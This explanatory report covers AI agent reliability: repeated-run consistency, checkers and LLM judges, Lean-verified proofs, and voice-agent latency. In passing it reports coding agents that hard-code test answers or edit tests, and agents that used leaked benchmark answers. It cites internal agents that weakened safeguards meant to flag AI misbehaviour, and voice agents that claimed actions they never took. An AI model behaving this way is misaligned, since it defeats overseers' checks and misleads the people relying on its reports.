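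The models differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions than in how well they handled broken tools. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Only a few sequences of tool calls make sense in τ-bench, so a slight misreading often does no harm. In an open web search, it can send the agent in a different direction. The fixed workflows that many companies use probably give some of the same protection.

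The agents scored highly for handling faulty tools, but the test was easier than it looks. The researchers made calls fail with a probability of 0.2, most often by timing out. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The first retry has a 30% chance of succeeding, the second 50% and the third 70%, so an error reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls would finish four runs in five without seeing an error. A live service can be down for an hour, which is a much harder test.

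Recent models are better calibrated than older ones, and Anthropic's are the best calibrated, but all the models were overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse. Averaged over both benchmarks, it ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. Even on τ-bench, excluding the tasks with the lowest confidence didn't make most models' remaining answers more accurate, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A shop that plans to send low-confidence refunds to its staff would first need to check that low confidence goes with bad refunds.

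The newest leading models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorized changes, correct amounts, identity checks and resistance to customers who push for exceptions. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across all the models.

Errors in the benchmarks distorted some of the earlier results. The models' calibration improved once the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence look overconfident. An audit of GAIA found that agents could access the answers in a file stored with the question or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The final version of the study blocks access to both sources.

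### Objections to the measurements

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that separate measurement would be pointless for an agent that never fails, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from that point.

The strength of this reply depends on the agent's accuracy. An agent with average accuracy *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so agents can still differ widely. At 99% it is 0.96, even if the remaining failures are completely random. The metric would then barely distinguish between agents, but a shop with a thousand requests a day would still mishandle ten of them and couldn't predict which.

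In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. A linear extrapolation of their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. They list this judgement among the ways they could be wrong.

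Some users want an agent to vary. A writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time, and an agent that knows several routes to an answer may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues say that users can drop or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose. For a refund agent, it makes sense to measure whether outcomes are consistent and ignore the sequence of actions, since it doesn't matter whether the agent reads the refund policy before or after the customer's order.

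Reweighting weakens the case for a single overall score. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on research papers, criticizes the preprint's equal weights and asks for guidance on choosing others, since a bank cares far more about harmful errors than about variable computing costs. The reviewer also asks whether some metrics overlap, which would make the average count the same quality twice. For most companies, the separate scores will be more useful than the overall score.

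The evidence comes from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each is worth nearly four percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results, and they plan to test products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Companies rely on the scaffold to make up for the model's weaknesses, so the study is better evidence about models in simple scaffolds than about deployed agents.

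The safety results also depend on a language model's judgement. GPT-4o read the record of each run, decided which rules the agent had broken, and rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such a judge makes mistakes, and they want people to validate its verdicts in future work. Software could confirm a wrong refund by comparing the database with the order, but it is harder to establish whether an agent gave in to an emotional appeal. The fall in violations is probably real, since recent models from all three companies show it, but the exact severity scores are less reliable.

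### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In late November 2026, the newest models on Princeton University's dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Other researchers have tested later models repeatedly, on different tasks. For the strongest models, the gap between succeeding on average and succeeding every time has narrowed on structured business tasks but is still wide on harder work.

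*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Software checked the final state of the records, including any changes the agent shouldn't have made. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and got 47.5% of tasks right all 20 times. On τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o had a similar average success rate but got fewer than 25% of tasks right all eight times. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement in consistency is large.

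Two other 2026 models in the same test did much worse. Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a company that retried each task until it worked would have rated the model highly, but it solved only 11% every time.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller losses among leading models. The researchers, who work for the software company Postman, tested 19 models on 467 tasks that involve calling other software, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. Requiring success on all five attempts lowered the leading models' success rates by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, but lowered the small model GPT-5.4 mini's rate by 26.3 points. All 19 models scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five was enough, and between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed, so their ranking mostly reflects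 differences in consistency. The models also completed long tasks more often than would be expected if errors at each step were independent.

Agents are less consistent on harder tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested models on auditing work, with eight attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average success rate of 69%, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 44% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had a similar average, 66%, but succeeded on all eight attempts for only 31% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 44%, but the newer model was slightly less consistent, succeeding on all eight attempts for 13% of tasks compared with 18% for the older one.

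| Source | Model | Attempts per task | Average success | Success in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues (retail) | GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | below 25% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 68.5% | 42.2% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 66% | 31% |
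| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% |

A model can be consistent on one kind of work and inconsistent on another. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on unfamiliar software, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9, the reverse of their order on the auditing tasks. But Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 of these coding tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A team that can test several attempts and keep a good one would do better with Opus, and one that gets only a single attempt with Astra.

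Even within one benchmark, an agent's consistency can depend on the type of question. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, found that Astra's success on yes-or-no questions barely changed over ten attempts. When the answer had to be a range of values, its worst attempts were much worse than its typical ones.

An agent can also fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. On one type of task, 11 of the 13 never got all three attempts right on any task, and the failures kept recurring. Retrying won't help with such tasks, but a company that finds them in testing can avoid assigning them to the agent.

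These newer results mainly concern repeated success. Running the rest of Princeton's tests on GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models would make it clearer whether they also handle rewording better or detect their own errors more reliably.

A benchmark that runs each task only once can't reveal differences between runs. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks that involve operating web pages. The model passed 52.5% of them in each run, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 87 benchmark tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 all five times.

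Running the same few tasks more times isn't enough to measure an agent's reliability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the variation between runs of one task from the variation between tasks. If a shop tests the same refund request a hundred times, it gets a precise success rate for that request but very little evidence of how the agent would handle a customer who wants one order refunded and another replaced.

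## Checking an agent's work with and without an automatic test

To measure an agent's success rate, a person or program must decide which of its results were right. This is easy on benchmarks because the people who write the tasks also write the answers. A company's live tasks come without answers, but software can still check some of them, mainly programming tasks, within minutes. For most other work, a person must check the result, and it may take weeks to find out whether that person judged it correctly.

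### Fast and slow feedback

Pan and colleagues interviewed teams with and without an automatic way to test their agent's work. One team's agent converts programs to run on a newer version of Spark, a system that processes large amounts of data. Another team's agent rewrites database queries to make them faster. Both teams can check the agent's code automatically by compiling it, which fails if the code breaks the rules of its language, and then running tests on it.

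If an agent rewrites a function that adds sales tax, a test might run it on a $100 purchase at a rate of 8% and check that it returns $108. If the function returns $100.08, the test fails and the scaffold passes the error message to the model, which can correct the code a few seconds later. Commercial coding assistants now write and test code within a single run, so an agent can make many corrections before a person sees anything.

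The insurance agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment, has no such test. Suppose it overlooks the policy's requirement for a specialist's letter. The request looks complete, no software reports an error, and the clinic sends it off. Weeks later the insurer rejects it, and the patient is still waiting. The agent's developers get feedback only through delays like this or financial losses, and by then the agent may have made the same mistake in hundreds of requests. The feedback is also hard to interpret, because an insurer can refuse a well-prepared request or approve a poor one.

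Pan and colleagues think the shortage of quick checks may influence which agents companies build. Among survey respondents with deployed agents, 80% named higher productivity as a reason for building one, and only 12% named reducing risk. A team can measure almost immediately how much time an agent saves, but to show that the agent has made anything safer, the team has to wait and see whether fewer accidents happen.

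### How the teams check

The 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation could choose several methods. The most common were human checking (74%), LLM judges (52%), which are language models that assess another model's output, and fixed rules (42%), such as a check that a form contains a valid policy number. Of the 16 respondents who used LLM judges, 12 also had people check the output. The sample is too small to establish that LLM judges are more common than rules.

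In the interviews, every team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. Experts write test cases and examine the agent's answers during development, and they often approve its proposals after deployment. One team used no automatic checks and adjusted each client's agent by hand in response to feedback.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, a set of tasks with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests, in which some users get one version of the agent and some get another. An A/B test can show which version users prefer or which saves more time, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, since a clinician who can't spot the missing letter will be equally happy with either version.

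The five teams with benchmarks had to build their own. One started from nothing and had experts label the right answers, while the other four drew on past test cases, system logs, code changes and support tickets. Several began with a small set of trusted questions and answers, then collected what users asked and had experts review and add to the set.

Writing test scenarios is slow. One team took months to write about 40 and six more months to reach about 100. Regulated industries have little public data to draw on, and a communications company in the study can't use one benchmark for all its clients because each has its own tools and local way of speaking. Even 100 scenarios give only a rough measurement. If an agent passes 90 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, even if the scenarios resemble real requests. The scenarios are more useful for noticing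 when a new model fails ten that the old one passed.

Many teams also don't know whether their agent is more accurate than what it replaced. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human work, and 26% believed there was no meaningful alternative. Comparison can be difficult even when an alternative exists. One HR agent replaced document searches, older software and employees' own procedures, so the team could compare how long requests took but had trouble isolating technical performance.

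Two of the interviewed teams, including the one with the insurance agent, use an LLM judge to decide which outputs experts should read. The judge gives each output a confidence score. Experts read the outputs with low scores and a random sample of the rest, and the other outputs go through without expert review. Whether this is safe depends on how often the judge is wrong and how often the agent is wrong.

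### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose an agent gets 80% of its outputs right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the checker accepts 760 right ones and 40 wrong ones, so 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the agent is right only half the time, the same checker accepts 475 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, so 17% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

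Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

(1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Equivalently, checking multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by *b*/*a*, which here is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, the odds of an error fall from 1:4 to 1:19. For an agent that is right half the time, they fall from 1:1 to about 1:5. A company that measures its checker on routine requests can therefore find that, when harder requests arrive, more of the outputs that pass the check are wrong than it expected, even if the checker is as good at judging them.

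When the checker rejects an output, the scaffold can prompt the agent to try again. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to be right, retrying increases the number of accepted outputs without changing the proportion of them that are wrong.

| Outputs that are right | Attempts allowed | Accepted, per 1,000 tasks | Accepted but wrong | Share of accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
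| 80% | 1 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 80% | 3 | 992 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 1 | 575 | 100 | 17% |
| 50% | 3 | 923 | 161 | 17% |

An output accepted on the third attempt has passed the same check as one accepted on the first, so it is no more trustworthy. With retries, the company completes more tasks but also sends out more wrong results, and the retried tasks take longer. For the weaker agent, allowing three attempts raises the average to 1.6 attempts per task.

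In practice, retries can work less well than this. Suppose the agent always gets 80% of tasks right and always fails on the rest. It words each failed answer differently, and each version has a 20% chance of passing the checker. After up to three attempts, the checker has accepted a wrong answer on almost half of the tasks the agent can't do, and 11% of all accepted outputs are wrong. With unlimited retries, the checker would accept an answer for every task, and 20% of outputs would be wrong, the same as with no checker. A company can avoid much of this by limiting retries and sending the tasks that still have no accepted answer to a person.

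Retries can also succeed more often than the table suggests if the agent learns why the checker rejected its work. A coding agent that reads "expected 108, got 100.08" has a good chance of finding the fault, so its second attempt is more likely to be right than its first. A rejection from an LLM judge that gives no reason helps much less.

A second check lowers the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which independent retries can't do. If two checkers with the same acceptance rates make mistakes independently and both must approve an output, only about 1% of the stronger agent's accepted outputs are wrong. However, the two checkers together reject 98 of every 1,000 correct outputs, compared with 50 for one checker. The error share falls much less with two LLM judges that read the same incomplete file, because their mistakes won't be independent.

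On the same figures, if the stronger agent handles 1,000 insurance requests, the judge sends 200 to experts, and the agent got 160 of those wrong. The judge accepts the other 800, which include 40 errors. If the experts also read a random tenth of the accepted requests, they can expect to find four of these errors. They then read 280 requests instead of 1,000, and 36 errors still go out, assuming the experts make no mistakes themselves.

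Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how many errors the judge lets through, since it removes few errors directly. If 5% of accepted requests are wrong, a sample of 80 has only about a 2% chance of containing no errors, whereas a sample of 20 has a 36% chance. If a sample of 80 contains 14 errors instead of the expected four, the team can tell that something has changed, perhaps an insurer's policy. The sample has to be random. If experts pick the requests that look odd, they will find more errors but won't be able to estimate how many remain.

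### Code that passes its tests

Tests are fast and repeatable, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of. A function that always returns $108 would pass the sales-tax test above. An agent whose only target is a passing test may write a shortcut like this, particularly when a real solution is hard. It may also edit the test if it has permission.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent that came across GAIA's stored answers, for example, could earn full marks without doing any research. Agents can also interfere with checks in live systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI described two such internal coding agents in an October 2026 incident report. The agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

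A team can make cheating harder by storing the tests where the agent can't change them and keeping some of them hidden. An agent that returns $108 every time will then fail a hidden test that uses a $50 purchase. But the agent can't use hidden tests to correct its work, because their error messages would soon reveal what they check. Teams therefore usually want some tests that the agent can see and others that they run only at the end.

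Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark in which some tasks were impossible, and it became a standard test of software engineering for new models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reported that some of the benchmark's tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, while others checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. Some of the benchmark's material had also leaked into models' training data, so a model could pass by remembering an answer.

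OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The audit combined a human-supervised review by agents with a separate round of human annotation. If every broken task rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score only about 70%. These are among the most closely examined coding tests, and few companies have the resources to examine their own as carefully.

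Checking an agent's work may become harder as models improve. The evaluation organization METR concludes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Code can pass fair tests and still not be worth keeping, because it may be hard for the next person to edit. For example, an agent might fix a sales-tax function by copying 200 lines from another file. Every test passes and the customer pays the right amount, but when the tax rules change, somebody has to find and update both copies. A maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter a shared program, would have good reason to reject that fix.

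*SlopCodeBench* (2026) studies this problem by having coding agents extend their own code over a series of tasks. It tests the program's external behavior and separately measures how much the code's structure deteriorates and how wordy the code becomes. Quality problems build up as the agents continue. This matters more for an agent that maintains a program for months than for one that writes a single-use script. Each change can pass its tests while making the next change harder, so a team that counts only passing tests would notice the decline in quality late.

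### Mistakes by LLM judges and experts

An LLM judge can assess qualities that are hard to write a test for, such as whether a letter to an insurer makes a convincing medical case. Its verdict depends on its input. If it is given only the agent's draft, it cannot detect that the insurance policy requires a specialist's letter.

How often a judge agrees with experts is a poor guide to how many errors it lets through. When 80% of outputs are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect expert 80% of the time. The checker in the example above agrees 92% of the time, yet it accepts a fifth of wrong outputs. A company needs to know both how often a judge accepts wrong outputs and how often it rejects right ones.

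The rate at which a judge accepts wrong outputs usually takes more labelling to estimate than the rate for correct ones, because a good agent produces few wrong outputs. Suppose experts label 100 random outputs, find 20 wrong, and see that the judge accepted four of those 20. The measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. If the agent is right 80% of the time, between 2% and 10% of accepted outputs are wrong. A team that can tolerate 3% still can't tell whether the judge is good enough. It could narrow the range by collecting known mistakes, but those may be easier or harder to spot than the agent's future mistakes.

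Human reviewers also disagree. In Pan and colleagues' own research, three people independently sorted survey answers by industry. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.64 across pairs of reviewers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most disagreements involved borderline cases, such as whether a system belonged under finance or corporate services, and a fourth person decided where the three couldn't agree.

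For comparison, the checker that accepts 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones would have a kappa of 0.75 against the truth. The survey reviewers' figure measures something different, because they had many categories and could choose more than one. Still, deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary is surely harder than deciding whether a company is in finance. If two experts would disagree about an insurance request, the team has no single right answer to test its judge against. It can write more detailed guidelines or pay for a second expert, but some cases will still be unresolved.

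### A checker that accepts no wrong answers

Pure mathematics can have a much stronger check. A group is a collection of transformations that describes a symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

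Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The agents produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days, or nearly 1.8 million lines a day. Nobody could have read the lines that fast, but nobody needed to, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checked every logical step, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

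The kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved. In the formula above, *b* is zero, so the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is also zero, however often the agents fail. An agent that finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts needs a hundred attempts on average, but the proof that passes is as sound as one by an agent that never fails. A company with an exact checker can therefore use many unreliable agents, and their failures will only waste computing time.

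Exactness is especially important in a long proof because later results depend on earlier ones. A separate project led by researchers at Tsinghua University has formalized four of the theorems leading to the classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the project's network contains 30,298 mathematical statements and that its longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. If each level had a 1% chance of containing an undetected error, the whole chain would have about a 1% chance of being sound.

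The kernel can't check whether the Lean text means what mathematicians intended. If someone defined "simple group" too narrowly, the agents might prove a valid theorem about the wrong objects. People therefore have to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which are far shorter than the whole proof. The Tsinghua project has more to compare because it translates the literature piece by piece. Its researchers list faithfulness to the original text as one of their four main technical difficulties, and their system stops and passes doubtful cases to a person.

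The work also tested how well human experts had checked the original proof. Axiom found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve, along with many smaller problems such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. The most substantial deviation concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for it and used a different one. The theorem still held, but specialists had left faults in the written argument that software could find.

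People still did a good deal of the work on Axiom's project. They gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof, and the project credits 31 contributors. An exact checker can reject a bad proof, but people or agents still have to choose which intermediate result to attempt next.

Few companies have tasks they could state in Lean, but many tasks have parts that a program can check exactly. For example, software can confirm that an insurance request includes every document on the insurer's list. Experts then have more time for questions that software can't check exactly, such as whether the treatment is necessary. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, or the software will check requests against outdated requirements.

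### Success rates for different research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's own coding agents performed very unevenly across tasks. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes.

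Ease of checking alone probably doesn't explain why agents were 54 points more successful at monitoring than at serving code, because software can check both. When a monitoring agent warns that a run is failing, later measurements often show soon afterwards that it was right. Engineers can compile serving code, compare its output with that of the old version and time how fast it runs. By the standards of Pan and colleagues' interviews, serving code is about as easy to check as coding agents' work and much easier than insurance work. Monitoring may even be harder to check in one respect, because a missed problem leaves no trace until somebody else notices it.

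The difficulty of the tasks is at least as plausible an explanation. Serving code has to work quickly across many machines, and a small change in one place can slow down another. Researchers may also step in sooner when a mistake could affect users, which would lower the rate of success without intervention even if the agent might have finished alone. They also choose what to delegate, so a researcher who has learned that agents monitor training runs well may hand over the routine runs and keep the unusual ones.

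OpenAI reports that success without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It similarly cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise may not be due only to better agents.

Counting only successes without intervention also leaves out tasks that succeeded with human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. On long tasks, then, a person who checks in during the work can turn many failures into successes, which a check at the end can't do.

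The figures are good evidence that an average success rate is a poor basis for deciding how much checking an agent needs. If the 79% and 25% were the shares of monitoring results and serving code that were correct, the checker that accepts 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work would leave errors in 5% of the accepted monitoring results and 39% of the accepted serving code. A team could reasonably check only a sample of the monitoring results, but it would need a far stricter check on the code or an engineer to read all of it.

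To find out how much checkability itself matters, a company would have to hold task difficulty constant. It could give agents the same coding tasks with and without access to the tests, and have engineers grade the results without knowing whether the agent had the tests.

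## Voice agents and the cost of every extra second

A customer who phones the shop about a broken kettle will wonder after a few seconds of silence whether the line has gone dead. In ordinary conversation, people typically reply about a fifth of a second after the other person finishes. They allow computers somewhat longer. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a voice agent for healthcare, cites research in which delays under a second felt fluid and longer ones began to feel disruptive. The agent's designers therefore try to have it start each reply within about a second.

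### A time budget for one reply

In the usual design, one program detects that the caller has finished speaking and another turns the speech into text. The language model then writes a reply, and a last program turns the reply into speech. The healthcare agent's designers allow 150 to 300 milliseconds for the first two stages together and 100 to 200 for the last program to produce its first sound. That leaves about 500 milliseconds for the model to begin its answer.

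A reply that needs the shop's records takes longer because the model has to run twice. The first run chooses the tool, and the second turns the tool's result into an answer (*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution*, 2026). The table shows the healthcare budget with a lookup added, using an assumed database response time of 300 milliseconds.

| Stage | Reply without a tool | Reply with one lookup |
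|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of speech and recognizing it | 150–300 ms | 150–300 ms |
| Model chooses a tool | none | 500 ms |
| Tool runs | none | 300 ms |
| Model begins its answer | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| First sound of the reply | 100–200 ms | 100–200 ms |
| Total | 750–1,000 ms | 1,550–1,800 ms |

Each additional tool call adds 800 milliseconds. A refund that requires looking up the order, looking up the policy and then paying would keep the caller waiting for more than three seconds. This estimate is optimistic because the 500 milliseconds covers only the time until the model's first word, and the scaffold can't run a tool call until the model has finished writing it.

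Other published budgets are similar. *AVTR-1* (2026), which describes software for animated speaking characters, allows 1,090 milliseconds for the whole voice agent, including 650 for the model and 120 for speech. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that a system running speech recognition and a small language model on the researchers' own hardware took about 1.5 seconds on average without any tools.

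It is hard to detect when a caller has finished speaking, because a caller who pauses to look for an order number also goes silent. Software that waits a full second before replying uses up the whole latency budget, but if it waits only a fifth of a second, it will often interrupt the caller.

Streaming, in which each stage starts before the previous one has finished, saves the most time. In an example from *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), recognition takes 400 milliseconds, writing the whole reply takes 800 and producing the speech takes 400, for a total of 1.6 seconds. With streaming, the speech program starts as soon as the model has written one sentence, and the caller hears something after about 0.9 seconds. Many newer voice models turn sound directly into sound, without a separate transcript, but they still have to wait for their tools.

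### Voice agents on customer-service tasks

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models complete tasks as well as how well they converse. It uses 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from the successor to τ-bench, but replaces the typing customer with a simulated caller. The scoring is unchanged, so the results can be compared with those from the text version. Under clean conditions, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts. Under realistic conditions, callers have varied accents, dogs bark in the background, some of the audio drops out, and the caller may interrupt or say "hold on" to someone else.

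GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31% and 51% under clean conditions and between 26% and 38% under realistic ones. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, completed 54%, just above the best voice model's score under clean conditions. Much of the gap between voice and text may therefore come from the lack of time to reason rather than from the difficulty of understanding speech.

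Ray and colleagues examined 43 failed calls on tasks that text models could do and most voice models couldn't, even on a clean line. Faulty reasoning by the agent caused 13 failures and faulty transcription caused 10. Agents often got stuck verifying the caller's identity because they misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out. One agent told the caller that it had updated a shipping address, but it had not called any tool.

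None of the three companies' models handled conversation well in every respect. Under realistic conditions, xAI's model interrupted callers nearly once per turn, and Google's failed to respond to almost a third of turns. OpenAI's always responded, but it responded even to coughs and remarks meant for somebody else. Accents lowered xAI's score on retail tasks from 48% to 30% and hardly affected Google's. Speech software generated the accents, so Ray and colleagues treat this result as only indicative.

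The benchmark provides little evidence about waiting, because its tools respond instantly and its callers are more patient than real ones. Its reported delays, about 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, are averages of the time an agent takes to reply and the time it takes to stop talking when interrupted. An agent connected to a slow database would take longer to reply.

Voice models have improved quickly since then. *𝜏-voice*, a post by Sierra, which developed the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The largest jump, 29 points, came with an xAI reasoning model. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives that model only 52.1% on the same benchmark, so small differences between scores from different testers mean little. In November 2026, Phonic 1 had the highest score on the leaderboard, 79.9%, close to the 85% that reasoning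 models reached in text.

### What extra reliability costs in seconds

Phonic 1 is also fast, producing its first sound in 0.61 seconds, so a better voice model isn't necessarily slower. But a given model usually takes longer to respond when it reasons more. The leaderboard lists several models at both their lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Seconds to first sound | τ-Voice score |
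|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal | 0.96 | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | High | 2.99 | 37.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Minimal | 0.97 | 38.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | High | 1.21 | 45.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | Minimal | 0.85 | 22.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | High | 4.28 | 29.4% |

GPT-Realtime-2.1 gains nearly eight points but takes a quarter of a second longer, a delay most shops would accept. Its smaller version gains seven points but takes more than three seconds longer. These delays also depend on the service that runs the model. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported 2.33 seconds for the earlier GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning, and the leaderboard now lists 1.14 seconds for the same model and setting.

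According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), developers can have GPT-Realtime-2 fill some of the wait by opening with a phrase such as "let me check that" while it works. The caller knows the agent is still there but gets the answer no sooner, so the time to the first sound can understate the real wait. Another method lets the model talk while it is still reasoning. In *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025), this cut the delay on a set of mathematics questions from about 15 minutes to less than ten seconds. However, the model may say something that its later reasoning contradicts.

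Callers' preferences push companies toward speed. For Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants held live conversations with two unnamed models and chose the one they preferred. Faster models tended to win, though the favourites also sounded more natural. The most popular, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal reasoning, completed only 74.6% of the tasks that required a tool, compared with 94.7% for the model that completed the most. In some conversations, the agent sounded as if it had done what the caller asked even though the tool call had failed. A shop that chose its agent by callers' preferences could easily pick one that sometimes fails to issue refunds.

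A second model that checks each reply adds more delay than its own running time, because it also undoes much of the benefit of streaming. In the streaming example, the caller hears the first sentence after 0.9 seconds, before the model has written the rest. If a checker has to approve the whole reply first, the caller waits 800 milliseconds for the model to write it and then waits for the verdict. If the checker takes half a second, the total delay is 1.9 seconds. If it rejects the reply and the model writes another, the delay rises to 3.2 seconds. Checking one sentence at a time keeps the delay to 1.4 seconds, but the checker may then approve "Your refund is on its way" before it has seen the sentence that gives the wrong amount. With either method, the checker can also approve a wrong reply or reject a correct one.

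Retrying a failed tool call can take even longer, because the scaffold first has to determine that the call has failed. If it waits two seconds before timing out, the caller hears two seconds of silence before the second attempt begins.

### Slow outliers

A latency budget based on typical times leaves out the occasional model call that takes far longer. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) note in *Speculative Actions* that the time a model takes to answer the same request can vary with how busy the provider is.

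Suppose a call to a model or tool normally takes half a second, but one in a hundred stalls for five seconds. The average is 0.545 seconds, which looks fine on a monitoring screen. If a task needs 20 such calls, the chance that at least one stalls is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Out of a thousand callers a day, about 180 would sit through a five-second silence. To reduce that to ten, no more than about one call in 2,000 could stall. A team that runs a voice agent should therefore watch its slowest calls rather than its average.

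The 18% figure holds only if stalls are independent. When a provider is overloaded, several calls to it in the same conversation may stall, so fewer callers experience a stall, but those who do have a much worse time.

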